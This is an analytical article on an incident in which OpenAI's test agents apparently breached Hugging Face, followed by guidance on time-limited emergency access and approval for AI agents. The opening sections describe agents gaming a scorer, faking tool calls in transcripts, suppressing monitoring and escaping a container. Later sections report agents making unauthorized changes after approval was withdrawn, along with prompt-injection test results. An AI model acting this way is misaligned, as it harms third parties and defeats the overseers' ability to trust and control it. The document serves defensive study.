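OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym from 7 July. Wijk and colleagues estimate that about 1,200 of them used the main message board, where they posted more than 70,000 messages and files by the end of 13 July. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. Once the attack was under way, more than 90% of the agents active on the board took part.

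Many agents had tasks that nobody could complete as intended. In OpenAI's tests, no model had solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks agents discussed on the board came from that group. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so they could trick it. The agents thought the scorer would read their transcripts for signs of cheating. As far as the investigators could tell, it did not, so the agents could have passed by submitting answers they already knew how to forge.

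The agents chose their own names on the board, usually based on their tasks. The agent that started the board called itself PHASEONE10841. A later agent with the same task and a larger budget chose a similar name, took over the first agent's notes and began assigning work to hundreds of others. As the board grew, agents ran into impersonation and faked messages, and they eventually devised a way to sign their messages cryptographically.

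Wijk and colleagues had to trace the messages back to the runs that wrote them. They searched the transcripts for the actions that had created 100 randomly chosen messages, and concluded that the agents in their collection of about 1,300 transcripts were responsible for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board. So investigators can connect messages to runs without separate credentials, but it takes a lot of work. The whole inquiry used about $400,000 worth of access to OpenAI's models. If Artifactory had recorded a verified run number with every message, much of the tracing would have been a database search.

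The transcripts weren't entirely reliable either. At least 96 of them, about 7%, contained tool calls that agents had faked, so the transcript showed one command while the system ran another. All the cases the investigators found were small tests, and the preparations for them were visible in the transcripts. OpenAI says none of the tampering attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see, whereas Wijk and colleagues found altered outputs in the transcripts OpenAI gave them. Both could be right if the monitors read a different record, but neither account explains the difference. Either way, the tampering is a good reason to get the record of an action from the service that carried it out.

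### The limits of the inquiry

Wijk and colleagues can't confirm most of the account of the shared credential, because nearly all the data they reviewed dated from 7 July or later, after the credential was removed. They did read the transcript of the agent believed to have been the first to gain administrator access on 26 June. Their review did not cover the events of 19 July or OpenAI's safeguards, response and planned changes. OpenAI is the only detailed source for the alert of 27 June, the removal of the credential and the 22 accounts.

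The investigators spent six days at OpenAI and relied on it to supply the data. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report, but they say any removal important to their conclusions is noted in the text. There was too much material to read by hand, so they gave much of the analysis to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. Those agents made errors, and the investigators say they can't rule out that some of the analysis was deliberately misleading. The overall counts are probably about right, since the message board itself supports them, but the descriptions of why agents acted as they did deserve more caution.

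### What OpenAI planned to change

OpenAI does not mention separate credentials for each run in its published plan. It lists least privilege and strong authentication among the basics that "remain as vital as ever", but most of the changes concern isolation. High-risk agents must run inside virtual machines, with two independent layers of network limits, and OpenAI is isolating, restricting or replacing the services they can still reach. It also wants to prevent an agent, or a service an agent has taken over, from changing its own network limits. These seem like the right priorities given how the attack happened.

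Part of OpenAI's plan relates to identity. OpenAI is setting up common monitoring across its research systems that will cover the use of accounts and permissions, and adding decoys that raise an alarm when an agent touches them. It is also building a tool that can find and stop evaluations by workload, agent type or task. Responders will need reliable labels on every run to use this tool, so OpenAI will need some form of agent identity.

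The biggest change is that after an alert, staff are now expected to justify continuing an activity rather than justify stopping it. OpenAI uses software to examine agents' written reasoning and actions, and aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of finding something worrying. The most severe alerts page someone at any hour. If the teams can't establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false, they are expected to pause the activity. On 27 June, by contrast, the evaluation continued because nobody thought it necessary to stop it. OpenAI is also working on a way to end evaluations automatically when nobody answers the page.

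OpenAI says this monitoring would have paged its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That may well be true, but OpenAI made the claim after studying the attack in detail, and no outsider has checked it.

### Findings and allegations since August

OpenAI wrote in a September update, *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*, that it had first understood the incident mainly as a security issue. It now attributes the intrusion to models that resorted to misaligned strategies, meaning ones that go against their developers' intentions, to solve hard tasks. Identity controls can limit what such a model reaches, but they don't address the misalignment that leads it to try.

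California sued OpenAI on 16 November. The Attorney General of California's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" and alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped. It also alleges that OpenAI told investigators it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* cautions that the company reported these cases itself and that they are not confirmed attacks. No court has ruled on these claims. According to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified.

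According to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), the state also cites a report that OpenAI made in October. OpenAI had discovered that agents working inside the company could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. If agents can do that, better alerts are of limited use until the monitoring runs somewhere the agents have no privileges.

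More outside scrutiny would help, but it depends on OpenAI's cooperation. In the autumn OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, two of whom had worked on the investigation of the attack. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that one of them feared OpenAI would use the dismissals as an excuse to end its relationship with METR. OpenAI says the three mishandled sensitive information, which they dispute. It also says it still intends to bring in outside evaluators.

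California's complaint also alleges that on 20 September, after OpenAI had begun to strengthen its security, an agent in a training run escaped its container and contacted an outside chatbot. According to IBTimes UK, the state claims that OpenAI detected this within minutes, but that nothing stopped the run automatically and it continued for another two hours until people intervened. Under the goals OpenAI had published in August, a severe alert that nobody could dismiss should have led to a pause within about an hour.

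## How can an agent be given emergency authority for a limited time?

OpenAI's agents took administrator rights that nobody had meant to give them. On the night the payments stop, the online shop's remediation agent lacks the right it needs to correct the database's connection limit. The shop wants to lend it that right for just long enough to make the repair. Hospitals had to solve a similar problem for doctors long before AI agents existed.

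### From hospital records to cloud administrators

A doctor treating an unconscious patient may need records that the hospital's software normally hides from her. Break-the-glass access, named after the glass over a fire alarm, lets her declare an emergency and open those records immediately. The hospital checks afterwards whether she had good reason. In the United States, the Security Rule under HIPAA, the federal health privacy law, requires hospitals to have a procedure for obtaining necessary electronic records in an emergency, but hospitals can design their own. *An Extended Consent-Based Access Control Framework* (2026) proposes a narrow version in which the doctor receives the smallest set of records relevant to the emergency, and auditors can examine every override.

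*Enforcing Well-formed and Partially-formed Transactions for Unix* (Povey, 1999) applies similar reasoning to shared computers. It describes an employee with a deadline who comes in early and finds that somebody has changed the printer's configuration. No administrator is around, and she normally shouldn't be able to edit that file, but she will miss the deadline if the system refuses her access. Povey complained that security systems rarely account for the risk of not granting access.

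Povey called his alternative "optimistic". It still blocks plainly dangerous actions, but it allows questionable ones, which may be legitimate even though they need privileges the user doesn't normally have. An administrator can reverse these later, because the system runs a questionable action only if somebody has certified a second action that undoes it. The system writes both to a log that nobody can edit. He thought this suited urgent, collaborative work such as health care better than accounting, where the risk of fraud is too high.

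His approach assumes that users generally behave well, seldom need the extra access, and cause only damage that an administrator can repair. These assumptions fit agents poorly. Fear of discipline may keep an employee honest, but there is no obvious reason it would restrain a language model. Reviewing an agent's emergency access afterwards can therefore improve the shop's rules, but the shop shouldn't count on it to deter the agent. An agent with a hundred runs may also ask for emergency access far more often than a person would. The shop therefore has to rely more on limits set beforehand than a hospital does.

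Break-the-glass techniques were established enough by 2010 that *Dynamic, Flexible, and Optimistic Access Control* (Peisert and Bishop, 2010) discussed their remaining gaps. Cloud companies have since made temporary access an ordinary product. In Google's version, described in *Package google.cloud.privilegedaccessmanager.v1* (Google Cloud), an administrator creates an entitlement that sets out the access available, who may request it, the maximum duration, and any approval needed. A user then requests a grant under that entitlement for a fixed time, and Google removes the extra roles when the grant ends. Google Cloud also recommends this for emergencies and advises recording the user's justification.

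### Routine elevation and emergency access

Suppose Lena plans to move the database to larger disks on Thursday afternoon, and the database agent will need an extra privilege for an hour. This is routine temporary elevation. She can request the privilege on Tuesday, a colleague can read the plan, and if he objects, the only harm is a delay.

Break-glass access is for emergencies in which waiting for normal approval would do serious harm. IBM's *What is just-in-time access?* treats it as an exception to the usual process, in which another person must approve a person's sensitive request, while a program's request is approved automatically if it fits a policy. IBM recommends logging emergency access heavily, limiting it to a short time and alerting others immediately when it is used.

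Some companies waive approval in an emergency and also loosen the limits on access. According to Emarsys' *Privileged Access Management (PAM)*, engineers at the marketing software company need a colleague's or manager's sign-off during business hours, but during on-call hours they can get full access without approval. That may be reasonable for an engineer who knows the system and has been woken to fix it. Under the same rule, an agent could get full access on any night by asking. An agent's emergency path should let it skip the wait for approval but keep the limits on its access.

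He and Yu (2026), in *Sovereign Execution Broker*, would give agents no emergency authority. In their design, agents never hold credentials for changing live systems. An agent proposes a change, a separate system certifies it, and a broker, a trusted program that holds the credentials, carries it out. Only human operators can sign an emergency override, and their emergency accounts share no credentials with the agents. This prevents a misled agent from using a crisis to get around its limits, but a fault that the ordinary rules don't cover always has to wait for a person.

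The shop seems better off with a compromise in which people choose a short list of emergency operations in advance, such as restoring the database's connection limit, and the agent can request only those. Any other operation has to wait for an engineer.

### The procedure, step by step

1. A person on duty, or a monitoring rule that the agent can't alter, declares an incident and gives it a number. If the agent could declare one itself, it could treat any refusal as an emergency. (A later section examines alerts that trigger grants automatically.)

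2. The agent requests a grant, naming the operation, the resource and the reason. If it asks only to "fix the database", the approver can't know what he is agreeing to. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects*, collected 17 security advisories about three agent products in which an approval didn't cover what the agent went on to do, or no longer should have. In one, the approver saw a command with some of its arguments missing. In another, an approved script ran after its contents had changed.

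3. The token service compares the request with limits that people set before the incident, covering the operations, the resources and the maximum time. Without them, a tired engineer has to decide at two in the morning what is too dangerous. *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?* (2026) argues that nothing observed during the work should raise such a ceiling, not even evidence of the agent's competence, because the agent may be able to manufacture that evidence. Only a fresh grant from the user can raise it.

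4. Somebody or something other than the agent approves the request. If nobody does, the agent is deciding on its own privileges within the ceiling, and the ceiling is the only protection left. The next section discusses who the approver should be.

5. The token service gives the run a separate emergency credential. If it widened the agent's usual role instead, every other run would gain the privilege too.

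6. The people on duty get a message at once saying what the agent may now do and how to cancel it. If the message comes in the morning, nobody is watching during the minutes when stopping the agent would help. *The Data Enclave Advantage* (2025) recommends a high-priority alert to the security team as soon as anyone activates emergency access.

7. The database records each action under the grant's number, in a store the agent can't alter. Otherwise a reviewer can't separate what the agent did with its emergency privileges from its ordinary work.

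8. The grant ends automatically at a set time. An arrangement that relies on somebody to end it will often fail, because once payments resume, everyone goes back to bed.

9. On the next working day, people review the grant. They ask whether there was an emergency, whether the agent's stated reason was true, and whether the change should stay. If nobody does this, emergency access gradually becomes the normal way to get things done. A grant that recurs every week is a sign that the shop should fix the underlying fault or give the agent a narrow permanent privilege.

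### A sample grant

For the repair to the connection limit, the token service might store this record:

```json
{
  "grant": "g-8851",
  "kind": "emergency",
  "incident": "inc-0417",
  "agent": "spiffe://shop.example/agent/remediation",
  "run": "r-20261007-0200-04",
  "resource": "orders-db",
  "operations": [
    "set connection limit",
    "take server out of service",
    "restart server",
    "return server to service"
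  ],
  "bounds": {
    "connection_limit": [200, 400],
    "servers_out_at_once": 1
  },
  "reason": "Checkout failing; limit is 40, last approved value 400",
  "ceiling": "db-emergency-v3",
  "approval": "a-2207",
  "notified": ["oncall-database", "oncall-security"],
  "starts": "2026-10-07T02:20:00Z",
  "ends": "2026-10-07T03:00:00Z",
  "cleanup_until": "2026-10-07T03:05:00Z",
  "renewals_allowed": 1,
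  "may_delegate": false,
  "if_refused": "return server to service, page oncall-database",
  "review_by": "2026-10-08T17:00:00Z"
}
```

The `run` field keeps the agent's other copies from using the grant, and `may_delegate` keeps this run from passing it to a helper. If the diagnosis is wrong, the `bounds` field still keeps the agent from setting the limit to zero, because it only allows values between 200 and 400. The `ceiling` field records which version of the limits applied, so that a later edit doesn't mislead a reviewer.

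The `reason` is only the agent's claim, based partly on logs that strangers can write to. A reviewer should check it against the database's record of the limit.

While the grant is open, the token service issues short-lived tokens that carry the number g-8851. The database accepts these tokens, not the record itself, as credentials for the listed operations. The agent keeps its usual identity throughout. Microsoft similarly advises keeping the identity stable and putting the time limit on the entitlement, instead of creating a new identity for each task.

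### Why a wider role is worse

An administrator could allow the same repair by adding the "change database settings" permission to the remediation role and removing it in the morning. That takes one command and needs no new software.

But a role belongs to the agent, which may have a hundred runs. Google's service attaches the temporary roles to the requester's account, which works well for an engineer doing one thing at a time. If the shop did this with its agent, the 99 runs not involved in the repair would also gain the right to change the database. A separate credential for the repair run avoids this, and cancelling it doesn't disturb the agent's everyday work.

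Issuing a new credential for each change adds little delay. He and Yu's system did this for every change to a firewall rule on Amazon's cloud service. The broker's checks, including this step, typically added about 137 milliseconds in total.

Microsoft's *Agent permissions in Azure SRE Agent* describes a remediation agent that customers can set to one of two permission levels. A Reader agent can diagnose faults and asks for temporary elevation when it needs to act. A Privileged agent permanently holds roles that let it make changes. When a Reader agent's own identity lacks the permissions a command needs, the user sees a "Grant permissions" button. Clicking it reruns the command with that user's credentials, and the result shows who authorized it.

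This makes the consent clear and leaves no permanent role behind. But it requires a user who is awake and has the necessary rights, so it wouldn't help the shop at two in the morning. A customer who wants repairs at night may choose the Privileged level, which gives the agent the standing privilege that temporary elevation was supposed to replace. The agent also acts under the user's identity. The scope in Microsoft's example covers Azure's whole management interface, which is far wider than one setting on one database.

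### Operations that no emergency grant should include

The emergency list should exclude creating accounts, changing access rules and altering the audit trail. Otherwise, the agent could create an account that still works after the grant ends, change an access rule to give itself a privilege that nobody approved, and alter the audit trail to hide both.

Some emergencies seem to need these operations. For example, if somebody removes checkout's access to the database by mistake, repairing it means changing an access rule. The shop can handle this with an operation called "restore the last approved access rules", which doesn't let the agent choose the rules. If the last approved rules were wrong, a person has to write new ones.

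Full disks are another common cause of failures, and the usual remedy is to delete old logs. Once the shop has copied the programs' own logs elsewhere, it can safely give the agent the right to delete the originals. The audit trail is on a separate system, so it can't fill the same disk.

### Ten minutes or four hours

Almost any grant is long enough for a change to one setting, which takes seconds. But suppose the shop runs its database on four servers, and a new limit takes effect only after a restart. The agent has to take each server out of service, restart it with the new limit and put it back, which takes six minutes per server. With a minute for a final check, the repair takes 25 minutes.

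A short grant limits how long an agent can misuse its access to the database, but it can make an outage worse if it ends mid-repair. If the agent gets a 10-minute grant at 02:20, it finishes the first server at 02:26 and takes the second out of service. When the grant ends at 02:30, the second server is still restarting, and the agent no longer has the right to return it to service. If that server is the one that records new orders, no customer can pay until an engineer wakes up and restores it.

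A simple rule prevents this. Let *r* be the time left on the grant, *f* the time the next step takes and *u* the time needed to undo it. The agent should start the step only if

*r* ≥ *f* + *u*.

If undoing a step takes two minutes, the agent needs at least eight minutes left before it starts work on a server. It has ten minutes when it starts the first server but only four when it reaches the second, so it stops before starting that one. The database keeps running, but each 10-minute grant now repairs only one server, so the shop needs four grants.

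A 4-hour grant avoids all this. The agent finishes at 02:45 and still has the right to restart the database until 06:20.

| Grant | State when the agent stops | Time the privilege lasts after the repair |
|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes, without the rule | One server repaired, one stranded, two unchanged | Repair unfinished |
| 10 minutes, with the rule | One server repaired, three unchanged | Repair unfinished |
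| 10 minutes, renewed twice without a gap | All repaired | 5 minutes |
| 40 minutes | All repaired | 15 minutes |
| 4 hours | All repaired | 3 hours 35 minutes |

*CreepScope* (2026) has a useful measure for the last column. It counts as excess any permission the agent can reach at a given moment but the rest of the job doesn't need. The job needs no permissions after 02:45, so the whole grant is excess from then on. For the 4-hour grant, that is nearly nine-tenths of its duration.

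The token service can close the grant early, as soon as the database reports the right limit on all four servers. Microsoft likewise advises returning an agent to its baseline privileges automatically when the work is complete. The original length still matters, because if the run crashes or goes wrong, the repair never finishes and nothing closes the grant early. A four-hour grant would then stay open for the full four hours. Forty minutes looks like a sensible choice, since it covers the expected 25 minutes with some room for a slow restart.

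### Renewal and unfinished repairs

The token service should treat each renewal as a new decision. Before extending the grant, it should check the database to confirm that the agent has made progress, because a stuck agent may mistakenly report that it is nearly done. The renewal should cover only the original operations, and the number of renewals should have a fixed limit, because an agent that can renew its grant indefinitely has a standing privilege. The agent should request renewal well before the grant expires, so that it still has time to undo the current step if the request is denied.

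Even so, some grants will expire partway through a step. The sample grant allows for this with `cleanup_until`. From 03:00 to 03:05, the only operation still permitted is returning a server to service. A small fixed program should do this if possible, since the agent may have caused the repair to overrun. Some network equipment similarly reverses a new configuration automatically unless an operator confirms it within a few minutes.

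Whoever resumes the repair has to find out how far it got. This is hardest when a request was sent just before the grant ended and no reply came back. He and Yu attach a unique label to each change so that the broker can check with the receiving service whether the change has already been made. They simulated 50 broker crashes. When the broker crashed before sending a change, no change occurred. When it crashed during or after sending one, the recovery software correctly determined what had happened and never repeated the change. If a service can't confirm whether it made a change, they treat the approval as used up and require a new one.

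Conditions may also have changed between approval and action. Another engineer might have woken up and begun restarting servers. He and Yu's broker compares the current state with the state at approval, and at its strictest it refused 4.2% of requests in a simulated workload. Even a changed description on a firewall rule could cause a refusal. Several people may be making changes during an outage, so such a strict check could block the repair. The shop should compare only what matters to the repair, such as whether the limit is still 40 and whether all four servers are in service.

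### Credentials and changes that outlast the grant

A grant can end while a credential issued under it still works. The temporary credentials He and Yu used, which Amazon's cloud service issues, last at least 15 minutes. If an agent with a 10-minute grant collects one nine minutes in, the credential stays valid for at least 14 minutes after the grant ends.

He and Yu deal with this by keeping the credential away from the agent. The agent sends its request to a proxy, which checks the details and uses the credential itself. The shop could therefore make the proxy refuse requests after the grant ends, even though Amazon would still accept the credential. When they cancelled approvals that hadn't yet led to a change, the broker began refusing them within 5.2 seconds. The delay was mainly because the broker checked for cancellations every five seconds. The design works only if the agent has no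 other route to the service.

Santos-Grueiro instead has the approval service issue a permit for one exact change. The database uses up the permit in the same operation that makes the change, so the agent can't use it twice or for anything else. But if someone withdraws the approval after the permit is issued, the permit still works until it expires, so it should expire very soon after it's issued.

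The agent's own memory can hold an outdated grant too. *Agent Memory Is a Surface for Endogenous Authorization Laundering* (2026) includes instructions for an agent to replace the old scope in its notes on current incident-response permissions whenever the security officer on duty narrows, closes or replaces a grant. An agent may fail to do this, or lose the update when it compresses its memory. Its notes can help it plan, but the database should never accept them as proof of permission.

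The agent's changes usually outlast the grant, and often should. For example, the connection limit should not return to 40 just because the grant has ended. But the agent may also have turned on detailed logging to find the fault, or scheduled another restart for 04:00. Each temporary change needs its own end time or an entry on the reviewer's list. Povey's rule, which requires the system to record how to reverse an action before running it, gives the reviewer a complete list of what to undo.

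Since no one can undo a disclosure, an emergency grant for a repair should not let the agent copy data out of the shop.

### How agents behave when their approval ends

Santos-Grueiro also ran the closest available test of temporary authority with real language models. Agents were given 18 tasks that involved reading an approval, preparing a change and writing it to a service. They were instructed to make the change only while the approval, and the conditions it was given under, still held. After an agent started, the approval's owner withdrew the approval or changed something it depended on.

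In some runs the agent received no signal. In others it received a notice with the result of its preparation step, or had a tool for checking the current status. The table gives the number of runs in which the agent finished the task by making an unauthorized change.

| Model | No signal | Notice | Status tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 26 of 36 | 15 of 36 | 26 of 36 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 of 36 | 10 of 36 | 32 of 36 |
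| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 of 36 | 1 of 36 | 2 of 36 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 17 of 22 | 0 of 23 | 17 of 27 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30 of 36 | 0 of 36 | 22 of 36 |

(The figures for Claude Fable 5 leave out runs in which its provider refused to answer.)

The first column makes the agents look more reckless than they were. When an owner silently withdrew an approval, the agent had no tool that could detect it. But the agents could have detected some other changes with tools they already had, and every model still went ahead in more than half of those cases. The status tool made a big difference only to GPT-5.6 Sol, which used it after the change in 34 of 36 runs, compared with 12 for Claude Sonnet 5.5.

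The shop should therefore tell its agent when a grant ends and not expect it to ask. The database also needs to check the grant at the moment of each change. When the services in the experiment did this, no unauthorized change went through. That result was guaranteed, because the services enforced the same rule that Santos-Grueiro used to judge the outcome.

A smaller test looked at what agents do after a refusal. GPT-5.6 Sol and the two Claude models fixed bugs in a program and then tried to publish the result, after the owner had silently withdrawn permission to publish to the live site. Without a check on the permission, they published to the live site in all 12 runs. With the check, they never published there, and in 11 of 12 runs they published instead to a test site, which the instructions had named as a fallback and which they had separate permission to use. This is a good reason to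 include the `if_refused` field in the sample grant. An agent that knows an acceptable way to stop may be less likely to try to get around the refusal, though the experiment didn't test that.

None of these agents was repairing an outage. He and Yu's security tests sent bad requests directly to the broker, so they measured how well the broker refused those requests, not how an agent would behave. No published test seems to have given an agent emergency rights during a failure or compared grants of different lengths. For now, the advice on how long a grant should last, who should approve it and how to review it comes from experience with human administrators, who can usually tell when a repair has gone wrong and generally stop when told to.

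### When the agent is what has failed

"Break-glass" also has a different meaning in guidance on agents. Amazon Web Services' *AGENTOPS07-BP04 Implement break-glass operational runbooks* uses it for the manual procedures that people follow when agents stop working or behave unexpectedly. In these procedures, people take back the agents' work rather than give the agents any authority.

The AWS guidance calls for a written procedure, or runbook, for each critical process that depends on agents. A runbook should list the steps, the credentials people will need, whom to call, how long the work should take and when to return to the agents. It should also specify when to start, so that nobody loses time arguing about it. AWS's examples are an agent error rate above 50% for 15 minutes, or a complete loss of the agents' infrastructure for five minutes. AWS recommends that staff talk through the procedure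 every three months and carry it out in a test environment twice a year.

AWS says the most common and most dangerous mistake is storing the runbook on a system that fails along with the agents. Emergency access can fail in the same way. If the shop's token service is down, the remediation agent can't get an emergency grant, and neither can an engineer whose emergency access depends on that service.

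*The Data Enclave Advantage* argues that even emergency accounts should have no standing permissions. Their holders would use them only to request temporary access, which several people would have to approve. This would protect the shop against a stolen emergency password, but it works only if the request system is running and several people answer their phones. The shop should follow this advice for nearly all its emergency accounts and keep one exception, a credential for human use that works when the token service doesn't. The shop should store it offline, where no agent can read it, and any use of it should immediately alert the people on duty. Twice a year, somebody should retrieve it and use it to correct a connection limit on a test database.

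## Who should approve an emergency grant?

At 02:20 the remediation agent asks the token service for permission to correct the connection limit. The request falls within the limits that people set beforehand, but it still needs an approver, and customers can't pay until the connection limit is corrected.

### Whoever asks should not approve

Separation of duties is the rule that no party may both request a sensitive action and approve it. Companies use it to stop the clerk who enters an invoice from also paying it, so fraud needs two dishonest employees.

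With agents, keeping the two parties separate takes some care. Another run of the remediation agent would be a poor approver, because a planted line that misled the first run will probably mislead the second. The approval also has to come through a channel the agent can't use. If the agent can control a browser in which Lena is logged in to the approval page, it can approve its own request.

The approver also needs evidence from sources other than the agent, because an approver who sees only the agent's explanation is mostly judging how well the agent writes. The token service can show the current limit and the last approved value from the database's records, along with the monitoring system's count of refused connections.

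Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a language model that reviews the actions of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The reviewer reads the user's messages and the agent's commands. It doesn't see the agent's explanations or other comments, which might persuade it to make a bad decision, or the results of earlier commands, which might contain hostile text. It did better in tests without them. But it sometimes can't tell whether the agent looked up the name of a job it is trying to cancel or made the name up.

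An approver can read the exact text of a command and still misjudge what it will do. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a command that cleans up a software project before rebuilding it. In one folder it deletes temporary files, and in another it deletes the source code and its history, because a file in the folder defines what "clean" means. The paper's system, Caper, runs each command in an isolated container, shows a reviewer model what changed, and restores the container if the reviewer rejects the changes.

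Wu and colleagues tested the reviewer on 102 tasks in which an innocent-looking command damaged a file, and on 102 matching tasks in which the same command was harmless. When the reviewer read only the conversation, 17.6% of the dangerous tasks ended in harm, and it blocked 61.8% of the harmless ones. When it also saw the command's effects in a trial run, 7.8% of the dangerous tasks ended in harm, and it blocked 1.0% of the harmless ones. They didn't test an attacker who detects the trial run and delays the damage. The shop could similarly try the new limit on a copy of its database before anyone approves it, although a copy without customers won't show how the change behaves under load.

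### Five arrangements compared

The delays for people in this table are rough guesses for a shop with engineers on call at night.

| Who approves | Delay | What it can judge | How it fails | What it suits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One person on duty | 5 to 20 minutes | Whether the diagnosis makes sense | Approves without reading, or doesn't wake up | Unfamiliar repairs that someone can undo |
| Two people | 10 to 40 minutes | The same, with a second opinion | Each relies on the other | Deleting data, replacing signing keys |
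| A fixed policy | Under a second | Only the conditions somebody wrote down | Its author didn't foresee the situation | Narrow, reversible repairs |
| A second model | Seconds | Whether the action fits the task | Misses harmful actions, or mistakes a vague remark for consent | Turning down bad requests before a person sees them |
| Nobody, with later review | None | Nothing until afterwards | The damage is permanent, or nobody does the review | Minor steps, such as one extra restart |

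### How carefully people read requests

Most of the evidence on human approval comes from coding agents, which frequently ask their users for permission. The 93% approval rate mentioned earlier came from Anthropic, whose *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports 97%. High approval rates alone don't prove carelessness, since most of the requests were probably harmless.

In a more worrying study from the same article, a research vendor gave 1,053 paid testers coding work and, partway through each session, replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. This looks like fatigue, though the testers who reached 50 requests may also have been the ones who clicked fastest. An engineer guarding her own database may well do much better, because the testers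 weren't working on their own projects. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, since it was making the case for its automatic reviewer.

People did better in a study with fewer and plainer requests. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), people from outside the software industry supervised a simulated assistant through 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the assigned task. Participants who had to decide on every action blocked about 60% of those seven.

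Unclear requests also cause problems. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had let actions through automatically, and in 31 the request showed a command but not its effect on the files.

*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) concludes that sending more requests to a person can even make things worse, though this comes from a model of a reviewer who tires, not a study of real people. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approvals may reflect fatigue or deadline pressure instead of trust. The shop therefore shouldn't automate a grant just because its engineers always approve it. Somebody should first check how earlier grants turned out.

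Emergency grants should at least be rare. Anthropic's users reject 39% of Claude's plans, compared with 3% of single requests. They may dislike those plans rather than find them dangerous, but they are evidently reading them. The shop should therefore ask its engineer to approve the whole repair at once, with a question such as "Raise the limit from 40 to 400 and restart four servers one at a time?", rather than ask about each step. No published study seems to have tested how well an engineer woken at two in the morning reviews such a request.

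### Adding a second person

Two reviewers who each caught 13.6% of dangerous requests would together catch about 25% if they worked independently. In practice, the second reviewer can see that a colleague has already approved the request, and may not check it carefully.

The shop can hide the first answer until both approvers have replied. It can also have a database engineer judge the repair and a security engineer judge whether the incident is genuine. The extra wait is worthwhile for actions that nobody can undo, such as restoring an old backup over the live database, but not for changing a connection limit.

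### Writing the decision down in advance

A fixed policy approves a request if it meets conditions that people wrote in advance. For the connection limit, the policy might require that an incident is open, that the database reports a limit below the last approved value, that the request is to restore exactly that value, and that no agent has had this grant in the past day. The token service can check all four conditions almost instantly, and the wording of the request doesn't affect the result.

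But a repair can satisfy the policy and still be a bad idea. If Lena had lowered the limit on purpose to protect a failing disk but hadn't yet recorded the change as approved, the policy would let the agent undo it.

OpenAI controls its own coding agents' network access with a policy of this kind. It allows expected destinations, blocks unwanted ones and requires approval for unfamiliar ones. Such a policy can easily end up requiring approval for most actions. When Yan let participants write standing rules, they chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, so most decisions came back to them. They then approved about two-thirds of the overreaching actions they were asked about. Overall, they blocked 20 percentage points less overreach than the people who decided on every action.

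The shop's policy should return yes or no wherever it can, because each "ask" wakes somebody. In Parkinson and colleagues' untested design, an agent that has used up its privilege budget sends its owner one batched request instead of many separate ones.

### A second model as the reviewer

OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, can act freely inside a sandbox, an isolated area, but needs approval to do anything outside it. In auto-review mode, a separate model gives that approval instead of the user. OpenAI's *Auto-review* documentation says this mode doesn't change the sandbox or other limits.

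*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) explains why OpenAI separated the reviewer from the agent doing the work. The main agent is under pressure to finish its task and may treat an approval as one more obstacle, whereas the reviewer only has to decide whether an action should run. In an illustrative sample of 10,000 actions inside OpenAI, 720 went to the reviewer, which refused seven. The main agent, Codex, found a safer way to continue after four of those refusals and stopped to ask a person after the other three.

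Most published error rates come from the developers themselves. The exception is *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026), which tested auto mode, Claude Code's reviewer, with deliberately ambiguous instructions for managing servers.

| Reviewer | Test | Dangerous actions missed | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex auto-review | Invented cases of an agent overstepping its task | 9.7% | Trębacz and colleagues |
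| Codex auto-review | Invented attacks using planted text, of three kinds | 0.7% | Trębacz and colleagues |
| Claude Code auto mode | 52 real cases of an agent overstepping its task | 17% | Anthropic |
| Claude Code auto mode | The commands shown to the 1,053 testers | 11% | Anthropic |
| Claude Code auto mode | 253 changes made under ambiguous instructions | 81% | Ji and colleagues |

The 81% is partly due to the reviewer not seeing every change. According to Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*, many of the risky changes bypassed the reviewer because the agent made them by editing project files, which Claude Code allows without review. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. A user who says "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) hasn't agreed to let the agent overwrite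 its history. Similarly, Ben's "get checkout working" could be mistaken for consent to almost anything.

Anthropic also paid Trajectory Labs to attack both products with planted instructions. No attack succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol with auto-review. But only 0.09% succeeded against Anthropic's latest models without auto mode, so the models account for most of that difference. The effect of a reviewer is clearer within Codex, where 19.03% of attacks succeeded without auto-review and 5.83% succeeded with it. OpenAI has since released a new version of auto-review.

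OpenAI also tried auto-review on records of its agents' attack on Hugging Face. In preliminary experiments, auto-review "would have flagged most of the dangerous actions" in each run tested. OpenAI developed the reviewer and tested it after the attack, and the company gives no figures for the runs tested or for false alarms. The agents had never faced this reviewer, so nobody knows what they would have tried after a refusal.

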